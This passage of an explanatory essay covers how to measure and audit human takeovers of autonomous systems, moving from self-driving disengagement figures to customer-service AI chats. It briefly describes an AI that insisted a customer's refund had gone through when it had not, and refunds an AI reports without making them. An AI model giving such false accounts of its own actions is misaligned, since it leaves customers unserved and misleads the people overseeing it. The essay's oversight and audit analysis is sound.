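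The most dangerous way for a company to improve its miles per disengagement was to intervene less. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the disengagement rate can fall because drivers come to trust an unchanged car, or because the company changes the threshold at which the software gives up control. Templeton wanted companies to tell their drivers to disengage if anything seemed at all scary, and a ranking by miles per disengagement penalises companies that do so.

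A count of zero takeovers can mean little. Cruise reported no disengagements for 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the state suspended its permits. Its cars had driven more than two million miles that year without a safety driver, so for most of its testing nobody was at the wheel to take over.

### Comparing a company with itself

One reply to these objections is that the trend within a single company is still informative, since its definitions and habits should stay roughly the same from year to year. Waymo relied on this reasoning in 2019, when it said its lower disengagement rate showed that its cars were getting better at handling varied situations.

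Apple's figures show how badly the comparison can fail. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), the company reported 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles up to June 2018, or about three per mile. It then began to report only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation, and had 28 in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The figure had improved about 6,000-fold, and the new definition could account for nearly all of it. (MacRumors gives the unfiltered rate as one every 1.1 miles, which appears to spread the early disengagements over the miles from both periods.)

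Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2021. The company attributed this to a new vehicle model, but it had also moved much of its testing from Silicon Valley to the busier streets of San Francisco. Templeton notes that nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two changes. The software may well have improved that year even though the figure got worse.

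Scores based on only a few disengagements are also unreliable. The market research firm IDTechEx ranked the Chinese company DiDi third in 2021 based on one disengagement in about 41,000 miles. A second disengagement would have halved its score. Zoox's 2023 average of 177,602 miles per disengagement was based on four disengagements.

Waymo's improvement from 2017 to 2018 is better evidence for the reply. The company had 63 disengagements in 2017 and roughly 110 in 2018, over more than three times as many miles, so the drop in the rate is unlikely to be chance. Drivers trusting the cars more could still explain part of it. Waymo also wrote in 2019 that disengagements in new territory were "a good thing", because they reveal problems to fix. We can't use the rate to tell whether the cars are getting safer if a fall counts as progress and a rise counts as useful exploration.

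A trend within one company is therefore a reason to investigate. It is evidence of improvement only if the definition, the roads and the drivers' instructions have stayed the same and there are enough events to compare.

Simulation can help with the investigation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports the cases where, in simulation, the car would have made contact with another road user if the driver had not taken over. This separates many needed takeovers from needless ones, provided the simulated road users behave realistically. It can't find cases where a driver should have taken over and didn't. Some of those end in a collision that the company has to report, but a customer whose chat needed a takeover may just close the window without reporting the problem.

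### Takeover rate and containment rate

The takeover rate is the share of conversations in which a person takes over, and the containment rate is the share that end without staff involvement. If takeovers are the only way to reach staff, the two always add up to 100%, so showing both on a dashboard gives no more information than showing one.

Both can mislead in the same ways as miles per disengagement. Employees in the telecoms experiment stepped in during most chats, but only for one message at a time, so an operator that counted only takeovers lasting to the end of the chat could have reported almost none. The Taobao AI handled only standardised requests, which are easier, just as quiet roads are easier for a self-driving car. An operator can also raise its containment rate immediately by hiding the button that calls a member of staff.

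Containment rates also count it as a success when a user gives up. If the Taobao customer had closed the chat after the AI insisted that the refund had gone through, the conversation would have counted as contained, even though the customer was still 55 short. The same applies to someone who leaves the chat to phone the company, unless the operator links the two contacts.

To judge takeovers, an operator needs to count both missed takeovers, where a conversation needed a person and didn't get one, and needless takeovers, where the AI would have handled the conversation well enough alone.

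The operator shouldn't try to eliminate needless takeovers, because a sound rule produces many of them. With a threshold of 0.90, a supervisor should take over when the AI has an 87% chance of being right. In 87 of 100 such cases, the takeover will look needless in hindsight because the AI would have been right, but the other 13 cases justify all 100 takeovers.

### Two agents and an audit

Suppose two AI agents each handle 1,000 similar conversations, of which 130 need a person. Agent A has 50 takeovers, all needed, and 80 uncaught failures. Agent B has 150 takeovers, 30 of them needless, and 10 uncaught failures. Supervisors solve every case they get, a takeover costs 4, and an uncorrected error costs 40, as in the earlier examples.

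| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate | 5% | 15% | A |
| Containment rate | 95% | 85% | A |
| Needless takeovers | 0 | 30 | A |
| Problems the AI solves alone | 870 | 840 | A |
| Missed takeovers | 80 | 10 | B |
| Needed takeovers that happen | 38% | 92% | B |
| Problems solved by anyone | 920 | 990 | B |
| Total cost | 3,400 | 1,000 | B |

An operator that looks only at how much the AI does by itself will choose A, which leaves eight times as many customers with unsolved problems. B needs 100 more takeovers to prevent 70 more failures, so it is the better choice whenever preventing a failure is worth more than about 1.4 takeovers.

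The operator's logs show the takeover and containment rates but not the missed takeovers. To estimate those, the operator can have people check a random sample of the conversations that nobody took over. Suppose reviewers check 200 from each agent and find 17 failures for A and two for B. Scaling up to A's 950 contained conversations and B's 850 gives about 81 and 9 missed takeovers, close to the true 80 and 10. Allowing for chance, the totals could plausibly be about 50 to 125 for A and 2 to 30 for B. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the audit is enough to choose between the agents. At two minutes per chat, reading all 400 would take about 13 hours.

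The sample has to be random. Reviewers who pick chats with low ratings will find failures faster, but they can't tell how many there are, especially if few customers leave ratings. Reviewers also need to check the order database for refunds that the AI reported but never made. If a user stopped replying, the transcript may not show whether they were satisfied or gave up. Reviewers can ask in a short follow-up message, and should otherwise mark the result as unknown instead of counting it as a success.

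Random audits are a poor way to find rare dangers. If one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency that the monitor missed, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. The operator should search for missed emergencies separately, with a more sensitive detector, and keep the results out of its estimate of ordinary failures.

### A record for each takeover

California's old rule is a reasonable model for a takeover record, except that an operator should use a fixed list of reasons as well as a sentence of free text. The DMV set no categories for causes, so researchers invented their own and classified the events differently, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes. An operator could also adapt useful fields from the new immobilisation reports, in which companies must record how long the vehicle was stuck, what they tried before a person drove it, and whether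 several vehicles stopped at once.

For a chat, a short record could hold:

- the topic, and the version of the AI and its instructions
- who or what raised the escalation, and why
- the times of the escalation, the supervisor's acceptance, their first useful message and the end of the chat
- what the AI had promised or left unfinished
- which notices the user saw, and when
- what the supervisor did, and whether the problem was still solved a week later
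- a reviewer's verdict on whether the takeover was needed, needless or too late

The operator also needs the monthly number of conversations on each topic, since a takeover rate means little without it. Escalations that nobody answered belong in the same log, because otherwise a user who leaves the queue after ten minutes will count as contained.

### An experiment on timing and notice

Records and audits show how often takeovers happen and how often they should have happened. To learn what effect takeovers have, the operator has to vary them at random, and should do so only where a short delay can do little harm, such as with questions about delivery dates or small refunds. Users who may be in danger, who ask for a person or who have a legal right to one should get a supervisor immediately, whatever group they are assigned to.

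When an eligible chat triggers an escalation, the software could apply the random delay suggested earlier for the Taobao alarms, so that a supervisor joins half of the chats at once and the others after two more AI replies. During those replies, the software should block payments and other actions that are hard to undo. It could also independently assign each chat one of two step-in notices. One would say that Maria, a member of staff, has taken over, and the other would also say what the AI couldn't do, such as see service fees. Both notices are honest, so the experiment doesn't require hiding a takeover.

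The operator should compare everyone assigned to each group, including customers who left during the delay and those whose problem the AI solved in its two extra replies. If it compared only the chats that a supervisor joined, the delayed group would be missing its least patient customers and easiest cases.

The main outcomes for timing are whether the problem was solved, whether the customer came back with it within a week, and how many minutes the supervisor spent. The notices need a longer follow-up. If the explanation works, customers who received it should take more of their later fee questions to a person but still let the AI answer their delivery questions.

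About 900 customers in each group would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of problems solved from 80% to 85%. Each customer belongs to one timing group and one notice group, so both comparisons can use the same 1,800 people. A service with 60 takeovers an hour, half of them eligible, would recruit them in 60 hours.

This design compares earlier takeovers with later ones. Comparing takeover with no takeover is harder to justify when the AI is clearly failing, but it is reasonable in low-risk cases near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and the AI's estimated chance of being right is between 88% and 92%, taking over is expected to be about as good as letting the AI continue, so the software can choose at random. The results also test the estimate. If the AI solves only 70% of the cases it keeps in that range, it is overconfident, and supervisors should have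 been taking over those conversations.
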